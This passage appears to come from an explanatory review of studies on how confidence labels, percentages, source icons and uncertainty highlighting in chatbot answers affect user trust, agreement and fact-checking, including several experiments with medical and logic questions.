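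Even when readers understand the confidence figure correctly, how high it must be before they can skip checking depends on the stakes. The ordinary traveller can skip the check if the figure is above about 94%, but the sound engineer, with ten times as much to lose, should check unless it is above 99.4%, so a "high confidence" label can't serve both. An inflated figure also misleads readers. If a chatbot shows 95% on answers that are right only 80% of the time, the ordinary traveller will skip a check that would have saved 9.6 minutes on average.

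### What people say they do

Warren and colleagues then ran a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked answers sometimes but not always, 39 said they never checked, and 14 said they always did.

This doesn't contradict the click records, since someone who checks one answer in fifty still checks some of the time. The questionnaire also counted a broad range of steps as checking, including discussing the topic with a friend and asking another chatbot.

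The most common steps were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common, even though 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question. People may want a confidence rating without thinking to ask for one. They may also doubt that a chatbot can judge itself.

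### Ratings of a screenshot

In June 2025, the same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons plus a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or nothing. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

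The type of indicator made little difference. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot most when it showed a plain confidence label and least when it showed a percentage, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from person to person). No indicator clearly raised or lowered trust compared with showing none. Once they knew, the differences between indicators disappeared. People who had seen a right answer then trusted the chatbot 1.9 standard deviations more than those who had seen a wrong one.

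The indicators probably stopped mattering at that point because a confidence figure adds nothing for someone who already knows whether the answer is right. Chatbot users at home usually don't find out straight away, so the earlier ratings are more relevant to them.

In those earlier ratings, people scored answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. The same groups also scored right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the marking influenced them about as much as the content did. Because the researchers put both markings on right and wrong answers, a wrong answer marked with high confidence looked roughly as accurate as a right one marked with low confidence.

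People who learned that the answer was wrong lowered their trust by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale. This sharp fall fits the fifth prediction, although they had seen only one answer from the chatbot. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by 0.57 points for answers marked with high confidence and 0.41 for those marked with low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging, and that cautious indicators may be preferable. But answers marked with high confidence started with better ratings, so trust in them had further to fall.

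Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical answers. Their analysis doesn't clearly support this, because the difference in perceived accuracy between answers shown with high and low confidence didn't vary significantly by topic.

The experiment's main limitation is that it measured how people rated a screenshot, not whether they checked the answer. Participants couldn't open a source, run a search or ask a follow-up question, and no decision depended on the answer. A display with a small effect on ratings could still have a large effect on checking. When Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the doubtful numbers in answers about cars, about twice as many people chose correctly on the hard task, but reliability ratings barely changed.

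### Marking answers, reasoning steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues measured whether people checked AI-written answers. Their 192 American participants, nearly all of them graduates, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and four of these answers were wrong. Participants could open the answer's links or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

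The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that connected the answer's main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer's words shaded red, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

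| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment (points) | Opened a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | no clear change | no clear change |

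Shading the words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people got no better at telling them apart. Showing a single percentage seems to have made people worse at this, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the answer, but people who saw it opened fewer links and ran fewer searches. They were also less confident in their own final answers, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25 without a display. No display clearly changed the share of questions people got right, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. The researchers compared the groups on about a dozen measures, so one or two of the significant differences may be due to chance.

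Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on individual words reassure people. This is plausible because a model can assign a high probability to nearly every word in a false sentence. If it has learned a common mistake, the words that express it may be highly predictable and so stay unshaded. A mostly unshaded paragraph may then look safe, as an unhedged answer can. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

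### When a display replaces a check

The arguments and percentages in the diagram come from the same model as the answer, so they may share its mistakes, even though weighing them can feel like checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display as a kind of "internal verification" in place of outside sources. One participant in this group didn't verify the answers because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

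People can check less without making worse decisions. Those who saw the diagram searched the web to check 15.7% of right answers and 33.9% of wrong ones. Those with no display checked 34.2% of answers overall, with no clear difference between right and wrong ones. The diagram therefore seems to have mainly reduced searches about right answers, as a good display should.

It is less clear that the percentages caused the improvement. The researchers deliberately used figures like those current models produce, without making sure they matched the models' accuracy. The written arguments may have exposed weak answers on their own, as contradictory explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Reading the diagram also took effort, and people who had it didn't finish clearly faster.

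Highlighting can reassure people even when it doesn't indicate confidence. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, asked 63 students to judge whether language models had answered maths and reading questions correctly. One group saw coloured highlights showing which facts in an answer came from the question. These students decided about 15 seconds faster than those without highlights. They accepted more of the right answers (84.5%, compared with 78.8%), but also more of the wrong ones (45.2%, compared with 27.8%).

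The highlights showed that the model had used facts from the question, but not whether it had reasoned correctly from them. Nguyen and colleagues still estimate that the highlights would improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because most answers are right. By the study's figures, this holds as long as fewer than about a quarter of answers are wrong. The students would make fewer mistakes in total but miss more of the model's errors.

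### Why some highlighting reduced overreliance

Highlighting has also made people more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance test. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. For some, the advice showed words in red if the model had given those words a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. Others saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

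| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |

Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance. It may also have made people reject more correct advice, though that increase wasn't statistically significant. Most of the effect looks like general caution, because people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice hardly changed. People who saw the highlights also rated ChatGPT's advice as less accurate and less helpful.

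The disclaimer did better, which is surprising because general warnings had little effect in other experiments. Its advantage didn't appear in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Highlighting didn't clearly reduce overreliance there either, and it made people less likely to adopt good estimates in full (30% compared with 47%).

Bo and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues both marked words according to the probabilities of closely related models, but Bo's participants followed the advice less, while Villavicencio's agreed with it more. One possible reason is that Bo's participants had already committed to an answer of their own, so a red word gave them a reason to keep it. Participants in Villavicencio's medical experiment saw the AI answer straight away and had little knowledge to check it against.

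The tasks also differed in how a reader could check a marked word. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can rework the doubtful step. A reader who sees a shaded word in an answer about an infection has to find a medical page and understand it. Villavicencio and colleagues describe one participant who reported checking carefully and was very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so their experiment shows that highlighting can make people think again but doesn't test whether it makes them look things up.

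In the car experiment, the red numbers were good warnings, and participants could usually check them with one more query. The medical participants had neither a reliable signal nor such an easy check, and Li and Aral's participants had no links to open beside the coloured text.

A display can also make checking easier by showing people what might be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 participants two long AI answers each and required five checks per answer. On one answer, labels rated the estimated support for a sentence as low, medium or high. On the other, the U-Lens tool listed the most doubtful passages in order of priority, with an explanation of what might be wrong with each and a suggested way to check it.

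Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on error-free passages with the labels, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in about 22 minutes instead of 29. A warning that a place name might be mixed up gives readers something specific to look up, while a "low" label leaves them to work out which part of the sentence is in doubt.

Participants had to use all five checks, so the experiment shows which passages people check, not whether they would check any if they had the choice. U-Lens also differed from the labels in several ways, so the ranking may have mattered more than the explanations. Participants' verdicts on the passages they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

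Highlighting only part of an answer can also discourage readers from checking the rest. *SpanUQ* warns that they may assume someone has already checked it. One of Mei's participants said there was no way they would verify a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked, while another spent extra time looking for problems it had missed. If an answer contains ten errors and a display marks seven, a reader who checks only the marked passages will miss at least three.
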